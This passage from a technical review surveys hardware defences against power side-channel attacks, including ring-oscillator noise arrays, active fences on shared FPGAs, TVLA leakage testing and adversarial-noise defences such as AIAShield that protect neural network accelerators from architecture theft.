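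A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. Chance produces such a value at about one time point in 150,000, but a trace can have thousands of points. On a chip with no leak, about one test in ten would exceed the threshold somewhere if the trace had 16,000 independent points. Goodwill and colleagues therefore require two separate experiments, and a device fails only if both exceed the threshold at the same time point and in the same direction. When comparing fixed and random inputs, they count only the middle third of the encryption, because near the start and end the chip handles the input and output, which an attacker may know anyway.

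Added noise lowers t by the same factor as it lowers a correlation. Noise with ten times the original standard deviation would reduce the 8.7 in the example to about 0.9, and the chip would pass even though it still leaks. For a constant leak, t grows with the square root of the number of traces, so about 1.6 million traces per group would bring t back to 4.5.

How much noise a chip needs to pass also depends on how much it leaks without protection. In trials by Goodwill and colleagues, an unprotected AES program on a smart card reached a t of 75 after four minutes of recording, and an unprotected AES circuit on an FPGA reached 190 after 50 minutes. To pass with the same number of traces, the smart card would need enough noise to raise the standard deviation about 17-fold, and the FPGA about 42-fold.

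### Switching rings on and off

*A Low Overhead DPA Countermeasure Circuit Based on Ring Oscillators* (Liu, Chang and Lee, 2010) introduced the kind of array that later designs build on. The design places 12 small rings beside an AES S-box, the circuit that replaces each byte of data with another. A control circuit combines the data byte with a random byte. Each of the eight resulting bits switches one ring, and each pair of bits switches one of the other four, so any 1 turns on at least two rings. A single ring used about 90 microwatts and the S-box about 150, so one ring would not have dominated the S-box's power use. If the random byte is uniformly distributed, the combined byte is too, whatever the data, so the noise is independent of the secret.

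Liu and colleagues tested the array in a circuit simulator. CPA found the key byte after about 4,000 traces without the rings, but failed with a million traces when the rings were running. By the theory in the previous section, increasing the number of traces needed by at least 250-fold requires noise with about 16 times the standard deviation of the original power. That much noise is easier to achieve in a simulation of a lone S-box than on a full chip, where other circuits are also active. The rings added 19% to the area of a table-based S-box and 53% to that of a more compact one.

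In *A True Random-Based Differential Power Analysis Countermeasure Circuit for an AES Engine*, Liu, Chang and Lee (2012) then described a flaw in their own design. The random bytes came from a pseudorandom generator that restarts from the same seed after a reset, so an attacker can make the noise repeat by resetting the chip before each trace. In their simulations, the noise blurred together the power distributions for two different keys, but resetting the chip separated them again.

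In the new design the rings also supply the randomness. Each ring has extra feedback connections that make its output irregular, and the circuit samples these outputs to decide which rings to run next. The sampled bits still repeat for the first few cycles after a reset, so the chip has to wait before it handles anything secret. With a reset before every encryption, an attack with 10 million traces failed to find the key byte, whereas about 9,200 traces were enough for the unprotected circuit. The new circuit added 6.2% to the area of the AES engine and 18.5% to its power use. Liu and colleagues had the design manufactured as a chip, but it is unclear from the paper whether the 10 million traces came from that chip or from simulation.

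In *Backing the Wrong Horse*, Asghar, Becher and Ziener (2025) use the same kind of rings without randomness. They argue that random noise only increases the number of traces an attacker needs, which agrees with the theory. They connected 70 rings to a single bit of AES data on an FPGA and switched them on whenever that bit did not flip. The usual attack relies on every flipped bit adding the same amount of power, so the rings make some wrong keys fit the measurements better than the right one. CPA found the key byte after about 3,000 traces without the rings, but still failed after about 46,000 with them active.

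Asghar and colleagues tried only CPA with the standard leakage model. TVLA would very probably show a larger leak than in the unprotected circuit, because 70 rings now respond directly to a secret bit. An attacker who models that bit separately could use this response as a signal, so the failure of this one attack doesn't imply that the circuit has no leak.

### Changing the frequency

A ring oscillator that runs steadily at 120 MHz appears as one narrow peak in the frequency spectrum of a power trace, while the signal from a clocked circuit spreads over a range of frequencies around the clock rate and its multiples. An attacker can therefore filter out the peak and lose little of the signal. A leakage test on unfiltered traces overstates the protection against such an attacker, because the ring is at a different point in its cycle in each trace and so still acts as noise in the test.

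The programmable oscillator of Yao and colleagues avoids the single peak by changing its length. Its bypass switches control six groups of inverters, two of 4, two of 8 and two of 16. The switches have 64 settings but produce only 15 distinct frequencies, because many settings give the same length. If all settings are equally likely, the ring has its middle length of 29 inverters one time in eight and its shortest length only one time in 64.

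One such ring had no significant effect on the spectrum of the chip's power use until Yao and colleagues connected it to an output pin. Once connected, the ring produced a sharp peak at 120 MHz when its frequency was fixed. When its frequency changed randomly, the noise spread from 22 to 123 MHz, a range that includes the AES circuit's 24 MHz clock. A filter that removed this entire range would also remove much of the cipher's signal.

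However, the ring changed frequency slowly. According to the paper, it did so every 2 milliseconds, or once in 48,000 clock cycles, while an encryption took 41 milliseconds. Within each period the noise is again one narrow peak, and the spectrum is broad only when many periods are combined. An attacker could in principle find and filter out the peak in each period separately. This would be much harder if the ring changed frequency every few clock cycles.

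Yao and colleagues then applied TVLA to 50,000 AES traces. They report a "dramatic decrease" in t with the ring running but don't say that it fell below 4.5, the threshold for a pass, so their result is only evidence of weaker leakage. The result applies to an attacker who measures the chip from outside. The paper doesn't report a test with an on-chip voltage sensor, which the noise might disturb much less because output pins on such FPGAs draw power from a separate supply.

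*RETRO* (Kavand, Niranjan and colleagues, 2026) varies both the number of active rings and their frequency. The circuit has seven rings in groups of one, two and four. Three random bits switch the groups, so every number of active rings from zero to seven is equally likely. Four more bits set the frequencies by speeding up or slowing down individual inverters, which avoids the bypass switches. The design relies on an experimental type of transistor. In a simulation of the S-box of Piccolo, a small cipher, CPA no longer identified the right key, but the paper gives no trace count and includes no TVLA.

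Kavand and colleagues criticise earlier arrays for producing noise in a narrow band, since all the rings run at one frequency. This is true of the ripple from each ring, but changing the number of active rings also changes the average current. If these changes are fast and random, they produce noise over a wide range of frequencies even when the rings are identical.

### Changing the duration

Nassar, Pankner and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology also randomised the timing in *Late Breaking Results*. Each of their rings is a chain of 13 to 65 inverters, adjustable in steps of four. A controller draws a random number R, runs all the rings for R clock cycles, stops them for R cycles and draws again. The length of each chain also changes at random, which varies the frequency and power of the noise.

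The test placed 32 chains beside an AES circuit on an FPGA board. Each chain has 65 inverters, and each inverter takes one LUT, so the array uses 2,080 LUTs. Unlike the programmable oscillator, the array clearly passed the leakage test. With the noise on, t stayed between −4.5 and 4.5 over 60,000 traces of a fixed input and 60,000 of random inputs, whereas it quickly left that range without the noise.

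The margin may be small, however. Because heat from the rings could damage the system, Nassar and colleagues had to reduce the array to the minimum they needed. An array sized to pass at 60,000 traces per group could easily fail a longer test. For instance, a constant leak with a t of 3 at 60,000 traces would reach about 4.5 at 135,000.

An attacker could exploit the schedule because all the rings stop together for half of each cycle of R on and R off. At any given moment, about half the traces should therefore contain no ring noise. If the attacker can recognise these traces, perhaps by their lower average power, they could discard the rest and attack an almost unprotected cipher. TVLA wouldn't reveal this weakness because it uses all the traces together. The prototype also uses a pseudorandom generator, which could repeat its noise after a reset, as in the first design by Liu and colleagues.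 Nassar and colleagues say that a real system should use a true random generator.

In normal operation the noise is off to save power. The system also uses the rings as sensors, because an attacker's shunt resistor lowers the chip's supply voltage, which slows the rings. Detection takes 256 chains, or 16,640 LUTs, and the noise generator uses only a subset of these, so the paper counts it as adding no area. A designer who doesn't want the detector would still need 2,080 LUTs for the noise generator.

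The noise would probably never start against a remote attacker who reads the voltage with a sensor on the same FPGA, because that attacker inserts no resistor. The same is true of an attacker with an electromagnetic probe, which all the attacks on commercial AI chips described earlier used. Even an attacker who inserts a resistor can raise the external supply voltage to compensate for the average drop, as the measuring instructions of Goodwill and colleagues recommend for ordinary tests. The remaining fluctuations might still trigger the detector. Nassar and colleagues tested with the noise on and off, and report no trial against any of these attackers.

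They also propose running the detector only every couple of minutes, because an attack on a cipher takes thousands of traces. Some attacks on neural networks need far fewer. Ganesan and colleagues recovered a small network's weights from 100 traces, and a profiled attack on the architecture can use a single trace. Either attacker could finish recording before the next check.

### A recovered key byte and a clean test on one chip

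Schaumont (2023), in *You Can Hide but You Can't Verify*, moved the approach from FPGAs to a custom chip, with 32 rings beside a small processor that runs AES in software. In the first version, the program switched on a random number of rings before each S-box look-up and switched them off afterwards. In simulation, the rings' power variations were about 100 times as large as those of the look-up, and CPA recovered no part of the key. On the real chip, CPA recovered key bytes using 50,000 traces.

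The difference came from a filter in the measuring equipment that blocks any constant part of the signal. Once the rings had settled, their current was steady for the rest of the look-up, so the filter removed most of their effect and exposed the cipher's signal. This is a practical example of the weakness that theory predicts for slow noise.

Schaumont then made the program change the number of active rings four times around the three most sensitive instructions. With 50,000 traces, CPA recovered only one of the four key bytes in the published plot. TVLA, also with 50,000 traces, found no leak during the look-ups. Both results can be correct, because the tests used different keys and Schaumont suspects that the recovered byte leaks outside the look-up. But a designer who relied on TVLA alone would have judged the chip secure.

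To address the limited number of traces, the paper requires a new key after every 50,000 encryptions. The owner of a neural network can't easily replace its weights in the same way, because new weights usually require more training. An attacker can keep collecting traces of the same weights for as long as the product is in use.

### What a pass proves

A clean test only rules out leaks large enough for it to detect. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, an assessment of an international standard that relies on TVLA, express the size of a leak as d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. With N traces split equally between the groups,

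t ≈ d · √N / 2

The Karlsruhe test used 120,000 traces in total, which gives a leak with a d of 0.026 about an even chance of exceeding the threshold. Much smaller leaks will usually go unnoticed. Whitnall and Oswald attacked three AES devices and found exploitable leaks with a d as low as 0.04, which a test of this size would nearly always detect. But they also cite successful attacks on masked circuits with up to 500 million traces, and suggest that evaluators take leaks with a d of 0.001 seriously. Such a leak would give a t of only 0.17 at 120,000 traces.

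In *Rabbit*, Galli, Matteucci and Zoni (2025) report no leakage in a test with 10 million traces of a defence that randomises the cipher's clock frequency instead of adding noise. A test of that size can detect leaks about nine times smaller than one with 120,000 traces. None of the oscillator designs above has passed a published TVLA test with that many traces.

A pass at a given number of traces doesn't even show that an attack with the same number would fail. Suppose power rises by an equal step for each 1 in a byte. A random byte has four 1s on average, with a standard deviation of √2. If the fixed input produces a byte with h more or fewer 1s than that, the gap between the groups is h steps, so d = h · ρ / √2, where ρ is the correlation that CPA would find. By Mangard's formula, CPA needs about 28/ρ² traces. Putting both into the equation for t gives

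t ≈ h · √28 / (2 · √2) ≈ 1.9 · h

A fixed byte with six 1s therefore gives a t of about 3.7, which passes, although CPA would probably succeed with the same number of traces. A fixed byte with four 1s gives a t near zero however strongly it leaks. More than nine in ten byte values have between two and six 1s, so the result depends heavily on the choice of input. Goodwill and colleagues chose a fixed input that produces at least one byte of zeros in a middle round of AES, for which t would be about 7.5. Anyone who applies TVLA to a neural network has to choose the fixed input with similar care.

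Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, objects that people use the t-test as a pass-fail check of whether a chip is "safe" without clearly defining the word. Schneider (2015), in *Leakage Assessment Methodology*, lists as one of the test's problems that it doesn't show how hard an attack would be. A pass on AES therefore can't be used to calculate how many traces an attacker would need to steal a neural network.

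The test is also poorly suited to detecting leaks of a network's architecture. Both groups of traces normally come from the same sequence of layers, so subtracting one average from the other removes the pattern those layers produce. A network could pass even if its architecture was clearly visible in every trace. To detect that leak, a tester would have to compare traces of different networks.

Weights do influence the comparison, because each product depends on both the weight and the input. But TVLA tests each moment separately, while an attacker can combine all the moments at which the network uses the same weight. The convolution layer in the earlier example had 576 such moments per inference. Suppose t is 0.2 at each of them, far below the threshold. If the gaps all have the same sign and the noise is independent, adding up the power at those moments multiplies t by √576, or 24, raising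 it to 4.8.

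## Key-recovery experiments with noise controlled by a voltage sensor

When a voltage sensor controls the ring oscillators, they run while the protected circuit draws little current and stop when it draws more, so total power varies less. The experiments in this section test protection for the ciphers AES and RSA or for programs on ordinary processors, but not for neural networks.

### The feedback loop and its delay

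A sensor on the chip, usually a TDC or a ring oscillator with a counter, reads the supply voltage at regular intervals. A high voltage means the protected circuit is drawing little current, so a controller switches on more rings, which run until the next reading. Le Masle, Chow and Luk (2011), in *Constant power reconfigurable computing*, built an early loop of this kind on an FPGA. They used a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a type common in industry, which responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. They demonstrated it on a circuit for square-and-multiply exponentiation, the main calculation in RSA.

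Ring oscillators can only add to a chip's power draw, so keeping the total constant means holding it at or above the protected circuit's peak. If the circuit averages 2 watts and peaks at 5 watts, the chip has to draw at least 5 watts all the time.

The controller also acts on an old reading. Let p(k) be the protected circuit's power at the k-th reading. Suppose the rings try to bring the total up to a target T but learn of each change one reading late. Then

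total(k) = p(k) + (T − p(k−1)) = T + p(k) − p(k−1)

While p stays constant, the total is exactly T, but each change in p appears in the trace at full size for one reading. For instance, if the circuit draws 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 and 2 and T is 10, the totals are 10, 10, 16, 10, 10 and 4. The attacker can still see when the power changed and by how much. If the power alternates between 2 and 8 at every reading, the totals alternate between 4 and 16, which is twice the swing without the defence.

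A real sensor also picks up the rings' own current, which makes cancellation harder. Suppose the controller cuts the rings' power by K units for every extra unit of total power in the last reading. If the loop settles, a lasting rise of Δ in the protected circuit's power raises total power by Δ / (1 + K). Cancelling most of the rise requires a large K, but if K is above 1, each correction overshoots by more than the one before and the loop becomes unstable. In this simplified model, a controller that uses only the latest reading must therefore leave more than half of a lasting change visible. A controller that accumulates past errors, such as a PID controller, can eventually cancel a lasting change, but the start of the change remains visible.

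### The active fence

*Active Fences against Voltage-based Side Channels in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* (Krautter, Gnad and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known design, the active fence, for shared cloud FPGAs. The attacker is another customer with a time-to-digital converter (TDC). Krautter's doctoral thesis, *Analysis and Mitigation of Remote Side-Channel and Fault Attacks* (2022), describes the experiment in detail.

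The fence is a block of 672 ring oscillators between the victim's circuit and the attacker's. Each ring is a single LUT whose output feeds back into one of its own inputs. The rings form 32 rows of 21, each row about as wide as the AES circuit, and a number from 0 to 32 sets how many rows run. This number comes from a pseudorandom generator in one version and from a second TDC on the victim's side in the other. In the sensor version, the controller subtracts the lowest reading from the first few encryptions from the current reading and switches on one row for each remaining step.

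The team put the fence on an ECP5, a small Lattice FPGA. The AES circuit ran at 12.5 MHz and the attacker's sensor at 100 MHz. They limited the fence's sensor to 50 MHz because they assumed an attacker can usually measure faster than the victim. The fence could therefore take up to 20 nanoseconds to detect a burst of current at the start of an AES clock cycle, which is the time of two of the attacker's eight readings per cycle.

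They then used CPA to recover the first byte of the last round key:

| Arrangement | Traces needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No fence | 1,800 | – |
| Random control, rings placed by the design software | 80,000 | 44-fold |
| Random control, rings in rows | 120,000 | 67-fold |
| Sensor control, rings in rows | 300,000 | 167-fold |

Random control alone provided most of the protection. Using the sensor improved on it by a factor of 2.5, and placement in tidy rows improved on the software's placement by a factor of 1.5.

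A 167-fold increase in traces corresponds to a correlation about 13 times lower. Flattening the signal probably explains little of this drop, because the fence's controller uses only the latest reading. Even halving the signal would only raise the number of traces needed about fourfold. The rest of the drop presumably comes from added noise. Small fluctuations in the sensor's reading switch rings on and off 21 at a time, so the fence may work mainly as a noise generator triggered by the voltage. Krautter suggests replacing the clocked sensor with one that responds almost instantly, which would be a good test of how much flattening can contribute.

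Morid Ahmadi and colleagues later wrote that adding the fence to the AES circuit increases area by 100% and power by 50%. The area figure is right, since the fence is about as large as the AES circuit. The power figure is much less certain. It comes from the design software, which estimated 178 microwatts for the fence and 320 for the AES circuit, and Krautter warns that the software probably underestimates the rings' power.

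Another experiment in the thesis suggests that the undercount is large. On a different Lattice chip, 6,000 rings that ran for an eighth of the time increased the board's current by 81 milliamperes. That scales to about 36 milliamperes for 672 rings that run half the time. At roughly one volt, the fence would use 36 milliwatts, or 200 times the software's estimate. The two chips differ and the software may also underestimate the AES circuit's power, so this calculation can't correct the 50% figure, but that figure is too unreliable to base a power budget on.

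### Tests of the fence on other chips

Krautter reports one trace count for each arrangement, and such counts vary a lot between runs. In *Active Wire Fences for Multitenant FPGAs*, Glamočanin, Kostić and colleagues rebuilt the randomly controlled fence on an AMD Kintex-7 FPGA, again making it about as large as the AES circuit. Recovering the first key byte took 3,000 to 5,000 traces without the fence and 37,000 to 170,000 across six runs with it. The highest count with the fence was more than four times the lowest, whereas the sensor improved on random control by only 2.5 times in Krautter's experiment. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether the sensor helped at all, and the rebuilt fence had no sensor.

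Recovering the whole 16-byte key took about 30,000 traces without the fence and a million with it, a 33-fold increase. The original team found a 67-fold increase for a single byte under random control.

Glamočanin and colleagues also tested a way to waste more power in the same area. In their wire fence, each ring drives a wire that ends in a buffer, a gate that passes the signal on. The wire adds capacitance, so each ring draws more current. A wire fence has half as many rings as a ring fence of the same area, yet the attacker needed more than six million traces to recover enough of the key to guess the rest. Half of the wire fence caused about the same voltage drop as the whole ring fence. Longer wires helped little, apparently because their far ends were too distant from the attacker's sensor to disturb it much.

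These results may overstate how well both fences protect the key. A seven-bit generator set the number of active rings, and its sequence repeats after at most 127 values. An attacker who worked out the generator's position in the sequence could predict the noise and subtract it, but the experiments used only standard CPA.

Protection also depends on the chip and the size of the fence. Diktopoulos (2022), in *Mitigating Side-Channel attacks in the context of Multi-Tenant FPGA usage*, tested fences on a ZedBoard (a development board with an older Xilinx chip) and a newer UltraScale+ chip. With a fence smaller than the cipher, the attacker needed a little over ten times as many traces. Krautter cautions that a badly placed fence might protect much less. A cloud provider would therefore have to measure the effect on its own hardware, preferably at several positions on the chip.

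### SHIELD

Morid Ahmadi and colleagues designed SHIELD to reduce the sensor's overhead. It replaces the TDC with several ring-oscillator sensors and averages their counts. They compared 16, 32 and 64 counters at three positions and two sampling frequencies, and chose 32 counters close to the protected circuit because 64 were hardly more accurate.

The protected circuit performs RSA with a 1,024-bit key. It processes the key one bit at a time, squaring a number at every step and doing an extra multiplication only if the bit is 1. The extra multiplication uses more power, so an attacker can read the key by comparing each stretch of the power trace with a threshold. This attack, called simple power analysis, requires far less statistical analysis than CPA.

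SHIELD adds power in steps. When the count is high, meaning that RSA is drawing little power, the controller switches on one group of rings and moves its threshold to allow for their effect on the voltage. If the next reading is still above the threshold, it adds another group. It switches all the rings off once a reading falls below the threshold, or one reading after the last group has come on. If RSA draws little power for a long time, the total power should therefore climb, drop and climb again, so the trace is not really flat.

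The paper also leaves unclear how much of the gap the ring oscillators can fill. One passage gives their maximum power as half that of an RSA multiplier, and another gives it as equal. If it is half, the difference between a 0 and a 1 would shrink but remain visible.

With RSA running at 10 MHz, the rings took an average of 2.00 samples to respond when the sensor's reference clock ran at 10 MHz, 2.88 at 50 MHz and 3.28 at 100 MHz. The faster clock still gives a quicker response, because its samples are shorter. If each sample spans the same number of clock cycles, the response time falls about sixfold between 10 and 100 MHz. The delay matters less for RSA than for AES, because the work on each RSA key bit spans several samples.

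However, the attack in this experiment used traces from ring-oscillator counters too. An attacker with a TDC could measure at shorter intervals and might see the start of each multiplication before the rings responded. The published results don't include such an attack.

Morid Ahmadi and colleagues report that SHIELD increased the number of traces needed to extract the key 166-fold over the unprotected circuit and 4.5-fold over random noise. Random noise by itself reportedly gave a 48-fold increase and required 56.9% more area and 110% more power. These figures are inconsistent, because 166 is only about 3.5 times 48. The researchers may have used noise generators of different sizes in the comparisons, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

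SHIELD increased power consumption by up to 58% and area by about 30%. The power figure is again a software estimate. The area figure counts only flip-flops, the circuits that store single bits, and not the LUTs that form each ring's inverters.

The 166-fold increase is also measured from a very low baseline. In the paper's TVLA test, the unprotected circuit crossed the 4.5 threshold within 5 traces, the circuit with random noise within 50, and SHIELD at about 200. If an attacker needed five traces to read the unprotected key, a 166-fold increase would mean only 830. With the fence on AES, which had a nearly identical multiple, an attacker needed 300,000. Morid Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that SHIELD can't prevent differential power analysis and only makes it harder. SHIELD may be useful against an attacker who gets only a few traces, but a key that the circuit uses thousands of times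 would remain exposed.

### Following a random target

Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, in *Maya* (2021), argue that constant power is the wrong target. A controller can correct a deviation only after it appears, so the power always jumps when a program moves from one phase to the next, and these jumps are easy to find on a flat background. Adding independent random noise doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can average it away over repeated runs. Maya therefore makes the power follow a random but structured target, which fills the trace with false phases.

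Maya is software for ordinary computers and uses no ring oscillators. Its target at time t is

target(t) = offset + amplitude · sin(2πt / period) + noise

The sine wave imitates the repetition of a program loop, and the noise spreads the disturbance over many frequencies. Maya changes the offset, amplitude and period, and the average and spread of the noise, after every 6 to 120 readings. It takes a reading every 20 milliseconds, so each false phase lasts 0.12 to 2.4 seconds.

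The controller comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine near a desired state. If e(t) is the gap between target and measured power, the controller calculates

x(t+1) = A · x(t) + B · e(t)

u(t) = C · x(t) + D · e(t)

Here x stores 11 numbers that summarise past errors, and u contains the new settings. Maya can change the processor's frequency and voltage, force it to idle for up to 48% of the time, or run a "balloon" program that does pointless arithmetic to use power. Unlike a ring oscillator fence, it can lower power as well as raise it. Pothukuchi and colleagues calculated the fixed matrices A, B, C and D from recordings of how four training programs responded to changes in the settings.

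The tests used a strong attacker, who trained a neural network on traces recorded with the same defence running. For comparison, Pothukuchi and colleagues tried changing the same settings at random without a target, and using their controller with a constant target. The attacker's accuracy was as follows:

| What the attacker identified | Guessing | Random settings | Constant target | Random target |
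|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 11 programs was running | 9% | 94% | 62% | 14% |
| Which of 4 videos the computer was encoding | 25% | 72% | 90% | 24% |
| Which of 7 websites the user visited | 14% | 51% | 40% | 10% |

The constant target failed in all three tests, even with a controller far more sophisticated than the active fence's. For the videos, it did worse than random settings because the few peaks that distinguished one video from another stood out against the flat background.

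The random target lowered the attacker's accuracy to roughly chance. The 14% in the first test is slightly above chance, but a classifier trained only on the targets, which contain no information about the program, reached 12%. Most of the margin above chance is therefore probably not a leak. Programs took 47% longer on average and drew 29% less power, so their energy use hardly changed.

The activities in these tests last much longer than one step of a cipher. Sampling every 2 milliseconds instead of every 20 didn't help the attacker identify programs, because the phases that distinguish them last longer than that. Pothukuchi and colleagues exclude encryption keys from Maya's scope. They didn't build a controller to protect keys, but they estimate that it would have to be implemented in hardware and respond within about 10 nanoseconds, by looking up its actions in a precomputed table.

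### Longer layers and larger circuits

Sensor delay is much less of a problem when hiding a neural network's architecture than when protecting a cipher. A layer that takes 10,000 clock cycles at 10 MHz lasts a millisecond, so a control loop that responds in 200 nanoseconds would miss only 0.02% of it. A good controller could therefore hide the layer's average power almost completely. It would also respond to the activity that precedes the arithmetic, where the Mercury attack seems to find much of its information.

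The boundaries between layers are harder to hide. Each would leave a brief pulse, and an attacker could use the pulses to count the layers and time each one. These timings considerably narrow the possible sizes of a layer. The failure of Maya's constant target suggests that a trained classifier can use this kind of leftover signal.

A random target would surround the true pulses with false ones, but it might work less well for an accelerator than it did for Maya. In Maya's tests, even the average of 1,000 traces didn't reveal which program was running. One likely reason is that Maya keeps changing the processor's speed, so a program reaches each phase at a different time in every run and averaging blurs the phases together. Ring oscillators don't change an accelerator's timing, so the true boundaries would come at the same moments in every run while the false ones moved, and averaging would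 bring out the true ones. A designer could avoid this by also varying the clock or inserting pauses, but this would slow inference.

A weight's effect on power can last a single clock cycle, so a sensor loop would respond too late to cancel it, as it does for AES. The loop could protect weights only by adding noise. The fence's results on AES are therefore a better guide to how well it would protect weights than architecture, provided that the noise is as large relative to the accelerator's activity as it was relative to the cipher's.

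Meeting that condition takes a lot of area and power. The fence needed about as much area as the AES circuit, and an accelerator can be many times larger than that circuit. An accelerator that fills more than half of an FPGA would leave no room for a fence of its own size. The rings would also have to draw the difference in power between the busiest layer and the quietest for as long as the quiet layer runs. A fence can only add power, whereas Maya can also slow the processor during busy phases and so has less power to add.

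Larger arrays are also harder to control. Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023) point out in *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* that when many rings start or stop together, the supply voltage overshoots before it settles. A sensor that reads the voltage during this overshoot would mislead the controller about the network's activity, and the next correction could make the fluctuation worse. Waiting for the voltage to settle avoids the error but lengthens the delay. Yan, Chang and Zhang instead calculate the noise in advance, calibrate the rings to produce it, and compare the result with earlier noise defences on Nvidia's NVDLA accelerator.

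## Experiments on neural network accelerators with noise computed in advance

AIAShield, the defence that Yan and colleagues tested on NVDLA, exploits the fact that attacks such as Mercury rely on a trained neural network. Small, well-chosen changes to the power trace can make that network produce wrong results. The defender computes the changes in advance, and ring oscillators add them whenever the protected network runs. In 2026, *AdvProtego*, by Yan, Chang and colleagues, extended the method to leaks through processor caches and graphics memory. Both papers come from the group, centred on Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, that also developed Mercury. They deal only with theft of the architecture, since noise that repeats in every run does nothing to stop CPA from finding the weights.

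### How to mislead a trained model

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs that look normal to a person but that an image classifier mislabels. To construct one, a researcher computes the model's gradient, which shows for every point of the input whether raising it would make the answer more or less wrong, and by how much. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then takes a single step:

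x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the input, L the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is), ∇L the gradient of the loss and ε the step size. If the gradient for three input values is 0.2, −3 and 0.01, FGSM changes those values by +ε, −ε and +ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each step, it returns any value that has left the allowed range to that range and recomputes the gradient. Both methods can also steer the model towards a particular wrong answer by lowering the loss for that answer.

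Computed noise can do more damage than random noise of the same strength because its changes can all push the model's score in the same direction. Suppose that a change of ε at any one point in a trace shifts the score by ε · g. Changes at n points that all push the same way shift it by n · ε · g. If their directions are random, most of them cancel and the typical shift is only √n · ε · g. For Mercury, Yan and colleagues reduced each trace to 3,000 values, so computed noise would shift the score √3,000, or about 55, times as far as random noise. Real neural networks don't respond this regularly, and the true advantage is probably much smaller. It also disappears if the oscillators produce the noise late or at the wrong strength, because the changes then no longer push in the same direction.

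Because the defender doesn't know which model the attacker uses, they train a surrogate, a stand-in for the attacker's model, on traces from a similar board and compute the perturbation for the surrogate. This can work because perturbations that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task.

Before AIAShield, *DeepCloak* (İnci, 2018) used adversarial perturbations to keep a classifier that was otherwise more than 99% accurate from identifying which program a computer was running. Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Defensive ML*, object that two earlier defences of this type needed the whole trace before they could compute the perturbation, by which time an attacker would already have recorded it. But a neural network accelerator's runs are usually similar enough that the defender can record one run and use it to protect the next.

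The ring oscillators that Asghar and colleagues connected to a bit of AES data also misled an attacker rather than hiding the signal under random noise, though they used no trained model. With the rings active, one wrong key had a correlation of 0.98 with the measurements, compared with 0.85 for the right key.

### A wrong architecture or a bad one

AIAShield has two versions. The simpler one, model similarity reduction, is meant to make the attacker recover an architecture as different as possible from the real one. The defender runs the protected network many times and applies FGSM to each trace. The resulting perturbations differ somewhat from trace to trace, so the defender adds them up and keeps only the sign of the total at each point, which amounts to a majority vote. If the perturbations for 70 of 100 traces lower the reading at some moment, the schedule lowers it.

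Ring oscillators can lower the sensor's reading but can't raise it. The schedule therefore switches all the rings off where the vote is for a higher reading, and switches a chosen number on where the vote is for a lower one. The attacker's model should still receive nearly the perturbation that FGSM computed, because lowering the reading by 2ε at some points and leaving it unchanged at others is the same as lowering every point by ε and then changing each by −ε or +ε. Mercury removes the uniform drop of ε when it subtracts the mean from each trace.

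An attacker who recovers the wrong architecture can still end up with a network that performs well. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier tool that disguised a network's structure but sometimes raised the stolen version's accuracy by 2.5%. AIAShield's other version, model utility reduction, therefore steers the attacker towards one architecture chosen to perform poorly.

The defender finds this decoy with neural architecture search, a method for designing networks automatically. A controller proposes architectures and is normally rewarded with the accuracy of each, so it learns to propose better ones. Yan and colleagues changed the reward to 1 minus the accuracy, so the controller learned to propose less accurate networks. For MNIST, the search settled on one convolution layer and two fully connected layers, which still classified 92.5% of the digits correctly. For CIFAR-10, it settled on one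 convolution layer and one fully connected layer, which were 40.0% accurate.

PGD then computes noise that makes the surrogate output the decoy. When Yan and colleagues combined perturbations computed separately for each trace, as in the FGSM version, the result worked poorly on new traces. They think noise aimed at one exact output is more sensitive to small differences between runs. They instead build up a single perturbation, one trace at a time. The algorithm adds the current perturbation to the next trace, uses PGD to compute an improvement, adds that to the perturbation and limits its values to the permitted range.

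### Producing the noise with ring oscillators

Each of AIAShield's rings uses four LUTs, three as inverters and one as a gate that switches the ring on and off and prevents stray pulses. The 2,048 rings, arranged in 32 sets of 64, use 8,192 LUTs. The control circuitry brings the total to 8,251 LUTs and 170 flip-flops. A processor on the same chip controls the array by writing a 32-bit number, with one bit for each set.

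Switching whole sets gives only 33 levels of noise, including zero. For finer steps, the controller also varies how long the sets run, from one to ten out of every ten sensor readings. The 32 set counts and ten durations, plus the option of leaving everything off, give 321 patterns. Many of these should draw the same average current. For example, four sets running half the time should match two sets running all the time. Multiplying the 32 counts by the ten durations gives only 161 different products, so the real resolution may be about half of what 321 patterns would suggest.

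The supply voltage also overshoots, downwards when many rings start and upwards when they stop, and the effect of a pattern can depend on the rings' activity just before it. The noise on the chip could therefore be quite different from the noise the schedule was designed to produce.

Yan and colleagues correct for this by repeated measurement. They play the patterns on the board in the order in which the schedule uses them and record the average of ten sensor readings for each. They also measure the patterns that the schedule doesn't use. Then they sort all the patterns by their measured effect and renumber them. If pattern 150 turns out to have a stronger effect than pattern 151, for instance, the two swap places. They play the renumbered schedule, compare each measured level with the one they wanted, move the wrong ones by one level and try again. The process stops when

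error sum = Σ |wanted level − measured level|

falls below a threshold. The paper gives neither the threshold nor the error that remained.

The calibration applies to one schedule on one board. Temperature, age and small manufacturing differences affect the speed of a ring, so a manufacturer might have to calibrate each chip separately. Neither paper reports playing a schedule on a second FPGA. In AdvProtego, Yan and colleagues argue that retraining the protected network normally changes only its weights, which barely affect the parts of the trace that reveal the architecture. If so, the owner needs a new schedule only for a new architecture.

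### What the oscillators cost

AIAShield uses 10.1% more LUTs than the unprotected accelerator, which Yan and colleagues present as the smallest increase of any defence they compared. The percentage is small mostly because the accelerator, NVDLA, is large. AIAShield uses far more LUTs than the 2,080 in the Karlsruhe group's array. Yan and colleagues also state that the defence occupies 1.28% of the FPGA, but this figure pools LUTs and flip-flops. AIAShield uses 3.8% of the chip's LUTs, which number about 218,600.

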